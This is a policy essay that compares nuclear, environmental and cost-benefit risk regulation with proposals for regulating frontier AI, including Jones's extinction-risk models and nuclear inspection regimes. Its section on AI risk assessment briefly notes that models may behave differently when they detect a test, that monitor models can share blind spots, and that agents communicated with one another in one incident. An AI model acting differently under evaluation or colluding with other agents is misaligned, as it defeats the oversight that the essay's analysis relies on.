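In 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which then oversaw nuclear safety, divided risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't usually press for further reductions. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning the operator must keep reducing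 them until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The legal test comes from a coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The Coal Board argued that it could not reasonably support every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board because it had not shown that securing this particular road was impracticable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are grossly out of proportion to the risk.

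The American cancer goal of 2 in a million is close to the British line for broadly acceptable risk, but the legal consequences of exceeding them differ. If a plant poses a risk of 1 in 100,000, a British operator has a legal duty to look for reasonable improvements, while an American operator has missed a goal but may have no duty to act if the plant meets the NRC's detailed rules.

### Radiation below the legal limit

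American operators do have a duty like ALARP for radiation doses, and the NRC now proposes to end it. Nuclear workers may receive up to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year at work, and members of the public up to 0.1 rem (100 millirem) a year from a licensed plant. The average American gets about 620 millirem a year from natural and human-made sources (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

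Regulators estimate the harm from radiation with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe. The NRC calculates that receiving 100 millirem every year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent. On the same assumption, giving a million people 1 millirem each would cause half a death on average.

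An effect this small is almost impossible to observe, because about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer anyway. The best evidence comes from nuclear workers. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) studied about 310,000 of them in France, Britain and the United States and found that cancer deaths rose with dose even among those who received less than 10 rem in total. That supports LNT, although 10 rem is a hundred times the public's yearly limit.

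If every dose does some harm, it makes sense to keep doses below the limit where that is easy. For about 50 years the NRC has required operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump told the agency in Executive Order 14300 to reconsider both ALARA and LNT. On 15 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep LNT and the existing dose limits, because it had found no alternative to LNT that was ready to use.

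Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe the replacement, a "graded approach to dose management". Operators would have to train workers who expect more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who might exceed 500 millirem. Operators could ignore public doses below 25 millirem and use a cost-benefit test above that. The limits would also become more flexible. A worker could receive 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stayed within 25 rem, and an operator could apply for a higher public limit in a particular case.

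Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, he says the resulting uncertainty makes reactors harder to design. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because many American states require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that speed unsafe.

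Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, has a better argument. She thinks ALARA was a fair idea, but that in practice companies kept pushing doses down and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". She would prefer a numerical limit. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports a similar complaint from the NRC, that people have read ALARA as a demand for reductions "without a reasonable stopping point".

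Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA, though imperfect, has kept doses very low, and that without it companies would lose their incentive to keep them low. He also points out that the NRC's own model predicts harm from the doses the agency would now ignore.

Lyman is right about the model. Under LNT, 25 millirem a year carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 80,000, about six times the NRC's goal of 2 in a million. The comparison is inexact because the goal is an average over everyone within ten miles, while the 25 millirem would apply to the most exposed person. Still, the current objective for radioactive wastewater, 3 millirem a year, corresponds to a risk of about 1.5 in a million. Caffrey's case for a fixed stopping point is sound, but the NRC could have chosen a lower one. It expects the change to save the industry only $9.53 million a year.

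Comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect in early 2027. Existing licensees would not have to change their programmes, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), so doses at today's plants might not rise quickly.

### Thresholds for AI

AI companies usually base their safety thresholds on what a model can do rather than on estimates of how much harm it will cause. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, rated a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and required stronger safeguards before such a model was released. Hastings-Woodhouse found that such thresholds were not always well defined.

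*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. A risk threshold addresses what the public cares about and lets a regulator compare AI with other dangers. But capabilities are easier to test than risks. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, so a company under pressure to release a model could adjust its assumptions until the estimate was low enough.

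Koessler and her co-authors propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than a thousand people. If ten groups a year seriously tried, each could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Developers would work out which abilities might push an attacker's chances above that level and test their models for those abilities. They would still have to guess the number of groups, but outsiders could see the guess and dispute it. Koessler and her co-authors think governments should ultimately choose the acceptable risk, which seems right, since a company that sets its own limit is deciding how much danger other people must bear.

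Others want to calculate the risk directly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run AI project have a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes how to trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in society. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions.

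### The 0.1 per cent rule and human extinction

The NRC's rule implies a very strict limit on the risk of human extinction from AI. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. The limit of 5 in 10 million for prompt death therefore caps the chance of extinction at 1 in 2 million each year.

Published estimates are far higher. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control within 100 years. The table spreads each median estimate evenly over the period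 it covers.

| Who | Median estimate | Average per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | About 100 times |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | About 800 times |
| AI researchers in the survey | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | About 1,000 times |

Company leaders have been gloomier. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, though he gave no date and did not mean only extinction. Formal company documents tend to use words instead of numbers. In a 2025 assessment, Anthropic described the risk of Claude Opus 4 causing a catastrophe through sabotage as very low but not negligible.

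All of these numbers are opinions, unsupported by any accident record or event tree. The superforecasters also gave AI only about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July of that year. But even if their extinction estimate were ten times too high, AI would still exceed the nuclear limit tenfold. AI would meet the limit only if the estimate were at least 100 times too high, and no evidence supports confidence that it is.

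The NRC's limit also applies to a single plant, and few people live near more than one nuclear site. But everyone on Earth would be exposed to a catastrophe from any frontier model. If ten developers each reached the limit, the total risk would be ten times as high.

### Scattered deaths and single catastrophes

Even this limit treats extinction too lightly. A 1 in 2 million annual chance of killing all 8.2 billion people equals about 4,100 expected deaths a year. A medical AI whose mistakes killed 4,100 patients a year, scattered at random around the world, would pose the same risk to each individual. But people could notice those mistakes, compensate the families and repair or withdraw the system. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the error, and there would be no later generations.

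The NRC's numerical goals for reactors also ignore how many people a plant affects. Its advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer goal, which was supposed to cover society, measures individual risk. A reactor beside a city can therefore meet the same goal as one in a desert.

Engineers can show the difference on a graph with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people on the vertical axis. The medical AI's curve is high on the left and drops to zero well before a million deaths. The extinction risk is a low, flat line that runs to 8.2 billion deaths. A regulator can draw a limit across the graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. The British engineer F.R. Farmer suggested a criterion of this type for reactors in 1967, using the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of deaths.

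The slope of the limit reflects how much worse a large accident seems than many small ones. In the simplest version, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Some regulators require it to be a hundred times rarer. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a milder adjustment, raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 people killed at once would count as about 4,000. The NRC left this out of its final goals.

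Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if it was expected more than once in 5,000 years. Even if the tolerable frequency fell only in proportion to the number of deaths, extending that limit to the whole human population would allow extinction about once in 800 billion years. The Executive did not intend its figure for this use, and no test could show that an AI system met the extended limit. A limit this strict would in practice forbid any system that could credibly cause extinction.

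### What a risk calculation for AI lacks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs failure rates, a manageable list of scenarios, and safety systems that fail independently or in ways that engineers can allow for. Reactor engineers get failure rates by testing pumps, valves and generators thousands of times. AI developers can also run thousands of tests to measure, for instance, how often a model helps with a dangerous request. But the result applies only to one version of the model and to the tricks that testers thought of, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

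Listing the scenarios is even harder for a general-purpose model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* identifies two of the main obstacles as the model's ability to adapt to new settings and the difficulty of seeing how it works inside.

Many of the worst AI scenarios also involve someone who is trying to cause harm. Unlike a broken valve, a criminal who fails to get past one safeguard will try another. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk, so those goals never covered the kind of danger that AI misuse presents.

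The weakest assumption may be that failures are independent. Copies of a model share flaws, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all. A company that uses one AI model to monitor another may have trained both on similar data, which can give them the same blind spots. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also communicated with one another, so multiplying their separate chances of misbehaving would have badly underestimated the danger.

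These gaps make the final number almost useless. An analyst might estimate that between 1 and 10 groups a year will try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, that 1 to 10 per cent of them will get past its safeguards, that 1 to 10 per cent of those will produce a working weapon, and that 10 to 100 per cent of the weapons will kill more than a thousand people. Each range spans only a factor of ten, but multiplying them puts the yearly frequency of such an attack anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

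A risk estimate can still help a developer decide what to fix. If the estimate depends mostly on how many attackers get past the safeguards, the developer knows to spend money on the safeguards and test them next. Estimates are also more trustworthy for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, because companies can check them against real losses.

Regulators licensed reactors for nearly two decades before they had probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They made pessimistic assumptions about equipment, required several layers of protection and preferred sites away from cities. AI regulators could similarly assume that a model will use every dangerous ability it shows in testing and that at least one safeguard will fail. However, distance from cities limited the damage from a mistake about a reactor, and AI regulators have no comparable protection once a model is in use around the world.

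## How are risks and benefits put on one scale?

Even when regulators know how likely an accident is, they must decide whether preventing it is worth the cost. American agencies usually compare costs and benefits in dollars. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate what a rule would cost and what harm it would prevent, put a dollar value on each item, and subtract the total costs from the total benefits.

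### Putting a price on a small risk

Deaths are the hardest thing to price. Economists use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $9 million, and on average one death would be avoided, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. Economists usually estimate it from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. Few people would accept $9 million in exchange for certain death, and the NRC (2022) stresses that the figure is "not a value placed on human life".

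The NRC prices radiation exposure by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer from one person-rem, which is a dose of one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. In 2022 it multiplied $9.0 million by a risk of 5.8 in 10,000 and got about $5,200, up from the $2,000 it set in 1995. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page now lists $7,300 in 2025 dollars, because the agency has raised the value of a statistical life to $12.6 million.

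Under the NRC's proposal to drop ALARA, operators could justify adding or omitting a protective measure by comparing its cost with the value of the dose it prevents. Kriha and colleagues report that the agency still offers the older figure, $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, as an example of a reasonable price. Unless operators update it, shielding that costs $6,000 per person-rem would look too expensive, although it would pass at the NRC's current price.

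Analysts also discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. They do this because money spent on safety today could have earned a return elsewhere, and because people in the future will probably be richer. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit of $1,000 in 30 years counts as $412 today, compared with $131 at 7 per cent.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a safety change that the NRC requires of a plant it has already licensed. The agency can order one regardless of cost if the plant needs it for adequate protection or to comply with existing rules. For any other backfit, staff must normally show that it would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost.

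Suppose a nuclear plant will run for another 30 years, and an upgrade would cut its yearly chance of a large release by 1 in 100,000. The release would give the public a total dose of 1 million person-rem. The upgrade therefore prevents an average of 10 person-rem a year, or 300 over the 30 years. The table shows what that reduction is worth.

| Price per person-rem | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
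|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million | $0.65 million |
| $7,300 | $2.19 million | $1.43 million | $0.91 million |

An upgrade that costs $1 million would pass in four of the six cases. A real analysis would also count the property damage and clean-up costs that the upgrade prevents, which can matter more than the radiation dose.

### Filters after Fukushima

Thirty-one American reactors had containment buildings similar to those at Fukushima. These buildings are small, so pressure rises quickly if the core melts. Operators can open a vent to stop the building from bursting, but the escaping steam carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap most of it.

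In November 2012 NRC staff gave the commissioners four options (NRC, 2012). The agency could keep its existing order on vents, require vents that would work during a severe accident, require filters as well, or set a performance target and let operators decide how to meet it. The staff recommended filters even though the benefits they could express in dollars did not cover the cost, because they also gave weight to defence in depth and to uncertainty about severe accidents. Beyond Nuclear (2014), a campaign group, quotes the staff as calling the filters a "cost-benefited substantial safety enhancement", so the staff believed the filters passed the backfit test once these other reasons were counted.

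A rough calculation shows why the filter's benefits in dollars fell short of its cost. Staff estimated that a filter would cost about $15 million. At the 1995 price of $2,000 per person-rem, it would have to prevent 7,500 person-rem on average to cover that cost through health benefits alone. If a core melts once in 50,000 years and the reactor has 25 years left, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the filter will be needed, so it would have to prevent 15 million person-rem in that one accident. That is about three times the lifetime dose that UN scientists estimated for the whole Japanese population from Fukushima.

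The result depends heavily on the inputs. At $5,200 per person-rem, the filter would have to prevent just under 6 million person-rem in the accident. If reactors also melted down about once in 7,000 years, as the worldwide record suggests, less than 1 million would be enough.

In March 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but put off the filters, giving staff a year to study them for a possible rule, according to ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, wanted to order filters immediately. Beyond Nuclear reports that three commissioners preferred the slower process of writing a rule and one opposed the order. A day later, the commissioners approved work on updating the $2,000 figure.

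NRC staff later called the filter rule "not necessary", according to Three Mile Island Alert, another campaign group, and the commissioners dropped it in 2015. The staff had calculated that the risk to any individual was already far below the NRC's safety goals, which do not cover land contamination. The filters may have been poor value, but the calculation was too uncertain to establish that.

### Mercury rules and their side benefits

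Coal plants raise a different problem, because the main benefit of a rule may come from a pollutant that the rule does not directly target. In 2011 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. The only mercury benefit the agency could price was preventing small IQ losses in children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught, which was worth $4 million to $6 million a year.

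But the equipment plants would install also removes sulphur dioxide and soot. The EPA expected the resulting fall in fine particles to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year, which brought its estimate of the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA was wrong to ignore cost when it decided to regulate these emissions. Justice Scalia wrote that it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of health benefits. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the EPA had considered costs later, when it set the actual limits. The majority did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and left open whether the particle benefits could count. By then most plants had complied, and the EPA later concluded that it had probably overestimated the costs by billions of dollars.

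Business groups have long complained that the EPA gives particles too much weight when it regulates other pollutants such as mercury, according to Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026). The complaint is fair if another rule would have removed the same particles anyway, because the EPA would then count the benefit twice. Otherwise, the deaths prevented by reducing particles are just as real under a mercury rule as under a particle rule. Analysts also count a rule's harmful side effects, so ignoring the helpful ones would be inconsistent.

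### The EPA stops pricing deaths from particles

The EPA no longer puts a money value on the deaths its rules prevent by reducing fine particles (PM2.5). It announced the change on 12 January 2026 in its economic analysis of a rule for gas turbines, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). In the analysis, quoted by Health Policy Watch, the agency wrote that it is "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it is confident enough in its models. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the EPA still considers the health effects.

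The EPA argues that its old estimates gave the public false confidence because they lacked ranges or other warnings about uncertainty, Newsday reports. But those estimates often included ranges. For example, the agency's 2024 analysis of an earlier, stricter version of the turbine rule put the benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

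The new analysis puts the cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year and gives no dollar figure for health. Anyone comparing the dollar totals will therefore see only a cost, and weakening the rule will look like pure savings. Under this approach, the 2011 mercury rule's costs would appear to be at least 1,600 times its benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* makes the same criticism, that counting only companies' costs produces an unbalanced assessment. An agency that is uncertain about the number of deaths should publish a wide range rather than a total that counts them as zero.

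### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Analysts model how much that ton warms the planet over the following centuries, price the effects on crops, health and coastlines, and discount the total to its present value.

Much of the damage comes late, so estimates of its present value depend heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $1,000 a hundred years from now counts as $138 today at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and about $1 at 7 per cent. In 2021 the Biden administration estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $14 with a 5 per cent rate, $51 at 3 per cent and $76 at 2.5 per cent. In 2023 the EPA updated its climate and damage models and used lower rates. Its new estimates were $120 at 2.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

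A coal plant emits about a ton of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, which often sells for around $40 wholesale. If each ton causes $14 of climate damage, the plant could still be worth running, but at $190 a ton, the climate damage alone would be several times the price of the electricity.

Economists who prefer high discount rates say that money invested elsewhere could leave future people better off than cutting emissions would. Those who prefer low rates reply that nobody is setting that money aside for the victims, and that a death in 2126 is no less bad than one today. This argument is partly about ethics, so more climate data won't settle it. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it.

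### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The FRONTIER Act would let a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so officials would need some way to compare them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers one. He assumes that AI speeds up economic growth but that each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. Society has to choose how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

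δ × v < g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate that AI makes possible, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent, so society should never start. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

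As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and staying alive means more, so v rises. With a 1 per cent risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma).

| When income doubles, an extra dollar loses | Years of AI use | Consumption rises to | Total risk of extinction |
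|---|---|---|---|
| Half its value (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Three-quarters (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Seven-eighths (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole extinction risk at once, when it adopts AI. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1 per cent, because there is a ceiling on how much money can benefit a person.

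The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. With 10 per cent growth, it would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent if AI halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100. Medical progress and extinction both affect how long people live, so the benefit of longer lives does not shrink as people get richer, the way the value of extra money does.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not extend lives, because more is at stake. If AI does extend lives, it rises from about 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. Few people would accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction in return for these benefits, which is a good reason to distrust the model in extreme cases.

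Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that his model leaves out the option of delaying AI to make it safer.

### How much is safety worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's yearly economic output per person of about $85,000.

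The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI poses a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

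He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, or roughly $6,900 a year for each American, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results count only people alive today. In the main case, adding one future generation of the same size raises the best amount from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

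Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison makes his numbers less surprising, but no one has measured how much extra AI safety a billion dollars would buy. The $10 million figure is also less reliable here than in ordinary regulation, because it comes largely from workers who face small risks at work, and because a whole country cannot pay more than it has.

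### Where the method breaks down

The probability of an AI catastrophe is the weakest input. With γ at 2, Jones's limit of 4.9 per cent for faster growth is just below the 5 per cent median estimate from the survey of AI researchers and well above the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and outcomes, but a government could approve or reject the same technology depending on which estimate it used. With γ at 3, the limit falls to 1.9 per cent, and the 3 per cent estimate from the AI experts in the forecasting tournament also exceeds it.

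Permanent losses create another difficulty, because comparing going ahead with giving up leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of bringing $100 billion in benefits and a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 billion in permanent damage. Going ahead would bring $40 billion on average, which is better than giving up. But if a year of testing would reveal which outcome was coming, and the delay cost $5 billion of the benefits, waiting would be worth $85.5 billion on average. Waiting is much less attractive if developers would learn little from the testing or if a less careful rival would go ahead in the meantime.

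The economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper objection in his 2009 work on climate change. Average losses are useful only if the probability of a loss falls fast enough as its size grows. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on, each possibility adds $100 billion to the average loss. The total then grows for as long as the analyst keeps adding worse disasters. Weitzman argued that we have too little experience of extreme warming to rule out this pattern, and that the result may depend mostly on where the analyst stops.

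William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions and that societies don't spend unlimited sums to prevent every imaginable catastrophe. Jones avoids infinite losses by giving each life a finite value and discounting the future. But if AI does not extend lives, the risk he would accept falls towards zero as the discount rate does. The result can therefore depend on how much weight we choose to give future generations, much as it does for carbon.

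A total of gains and losses also doesn't show who gets them. In Jones's model, everyone shares equally in the growth and the danger. For someone whose income AI doesn't raise, g is zero, so by the same formula any risk of extinction is too high unless AI helps them in some other way, such as better medicine. Jones also notes that poor people would accept bigger gambles than rich people because extra income means more to them, but that holds only if they receive the income.

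### The case for explicit numbers

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that officials who refuse to put a price on lives still do so through their decisions. If a $15 million filter would prevent an average of 3,000 person-rem and have no other effect, a regulator who rejects it has implicitly valued a person-rem at less than $5,000.

The hidden price put on saving a life can also vary enormously from one precaution to another. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared more than 500 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some saved money, while others cost billions of dollars for each year of life saved. In related work, Tengs and John Graham estimated that spending the same money more consistently could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Critics objected that the data included many rules the government had never adopted, but money spent on an expensive precaution still can't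 pay for a cheaper one that saves more people.

The defenders are right that every regulator has to compare risks with benefits. A regulator that lets a company train a dangerous AI model without estimating the risk is in effect judging that the benefits are greater, and one that stops the company is in effect judging that the risks are. But a regulator can write down its assumptions without basing its decision solely on a single total.

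One practical approach is for the developer to state the benefits it expects and calculate the risk of catastrophe above which those benefits would no longer justify going ahead. If that threshold was 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to present evidence that the real risk was lower. Outsiders could dispute that evidence, and the regulator could refuse permission if the developer had none.

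## Who inspects, and can an industry police itself?

A company's evidence about risk is worth little unless someone outside the company can check it. Two organisations do this at American nuclear plants. The NRC sends government inspectors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners set up and pay for, sends reviewers, including engineers from other plants.

### Government inspectors inside the plant

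At least two NRC inspectors work full-time at every American nuclear plant. The NRC's predecessor began testing the idea in 1974, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 the agency quickly extended it to every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. These resident inspectors read control room logs, watch operators, and observe tests and repairs of safety equipment. They check that the company has fixed the problems it knows about, and employees can come to them with safety concerns.

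The company must give the inspectors an office on site. The NRC's rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

An inspector who spends years at one plant may grow too friendly with the people there. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, makes them disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, and discourages them from joining social activities with employees.

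The NRC gives each inspection finding a colour. For problems with reactor equipment, the colour usually depends on how much the problem raised the plant's core damage frequency.

| Colour | Significance | Increase in core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million per year |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
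| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Any finding worse than green leads to extra inspections, as Power Magazine explains. Every quarter the NRC combines the findings with nearly two dozen performance indicators that the owners report, and places each reactor in one of five columns. Reactors in column 1 get only the standard inspections, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024). Regional offices examine those in columns 2 and 3 more closely, and NRC headquarters gets involved for columns 4 and 5. A reactor in column 5 may not run until the NRC is satisfied that its owner has fixed the problems. The NRC publishes most of these ratings, so a plant's neighbours and investors can see them.

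*Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported an NRC staff proposal to cut yearly inspection hours by 40 per cent, and those for emergency preparedness by 56 per cent, while keeping the resident inspectors. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that many inspections find little because the plants now do well in the areas inspected. An NRC employee replied that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. The low number of findings can't settle this argument, since plants may behave well partly because they expect an inspection.

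### How the owners police one another

Plant owners founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that they were willing to pay for it because they had realised an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against every plant. Each owner therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran theirs.

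About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a site. They compare the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee the training of plant staff.

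INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and keeps the grades from the public. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes that they might hide from an agency that can fine them. But at a closed yearly meeting, INPO's president has told the industry's chief executives how each plant scored. This is uncomfortable for executives with low-scoring plants, because those plants put the other companies' business at risk.

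A bad grade also costs money. The owners insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they jointly own that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If an owner ignores both its peers and its insurer, the NRC can still close the plant.

In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It also sends teams of engineers from other plants and keeps their reports confidential. Some of its members work under much stronger regulators than others. Tokyo Electric was a member but still left Fukushima Daiichi exposed to a large tsunami.

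### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Rees's best example of peer pressure is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. For years INPO had criticised how Philadelphia Electric ran it, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The company mainly blamed the operators. INPO's president, Zack Pate, thought people much higher up were at fault, and said so in a scathing letter to the company's directors in January 1988. The chairman and the president both left soon afterwards, and in 1989 the NRC let the plant restart under new management.

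INPO deserves credit for forcing a change in the company's leadership, which the NRC would have found hard to do. But its private warnings had failed for years, and the company's directors acted only after the plant was shut and losing money. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence for peer pressure backed by a strong regulator than for peer pressure alone.

Both sets of inspectors missed the same fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the chain reaction, and some of it had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident.

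The acid had been corroding the lid for years. Rust kept clogging filters in the containment building, and a photograph from 2000 shows reddish deposits running down the lid. NRC resident inspectors worked at the plant throughout and INPO's reviewers visited it, but nobody stopped the corrosion, and the NRC still rated the plant in its best category. By late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracked nozzles and wanted the plant shut for inspection by the end of the year. The agency let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced that decision. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

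Both inspectors trusted the plant because it had a good record, and both relied partly on what the company told them, so they did not provide two independent chances of catching a fault.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors run better than they used to. In 1980 the average reactor produced less than 60 per cent of what it could have at full power and shut down automatically about seven times a year. Since the early 2000s output has been around 90 per cent, with fewer than one automatic shutdown a year. Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's influence and linked it to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

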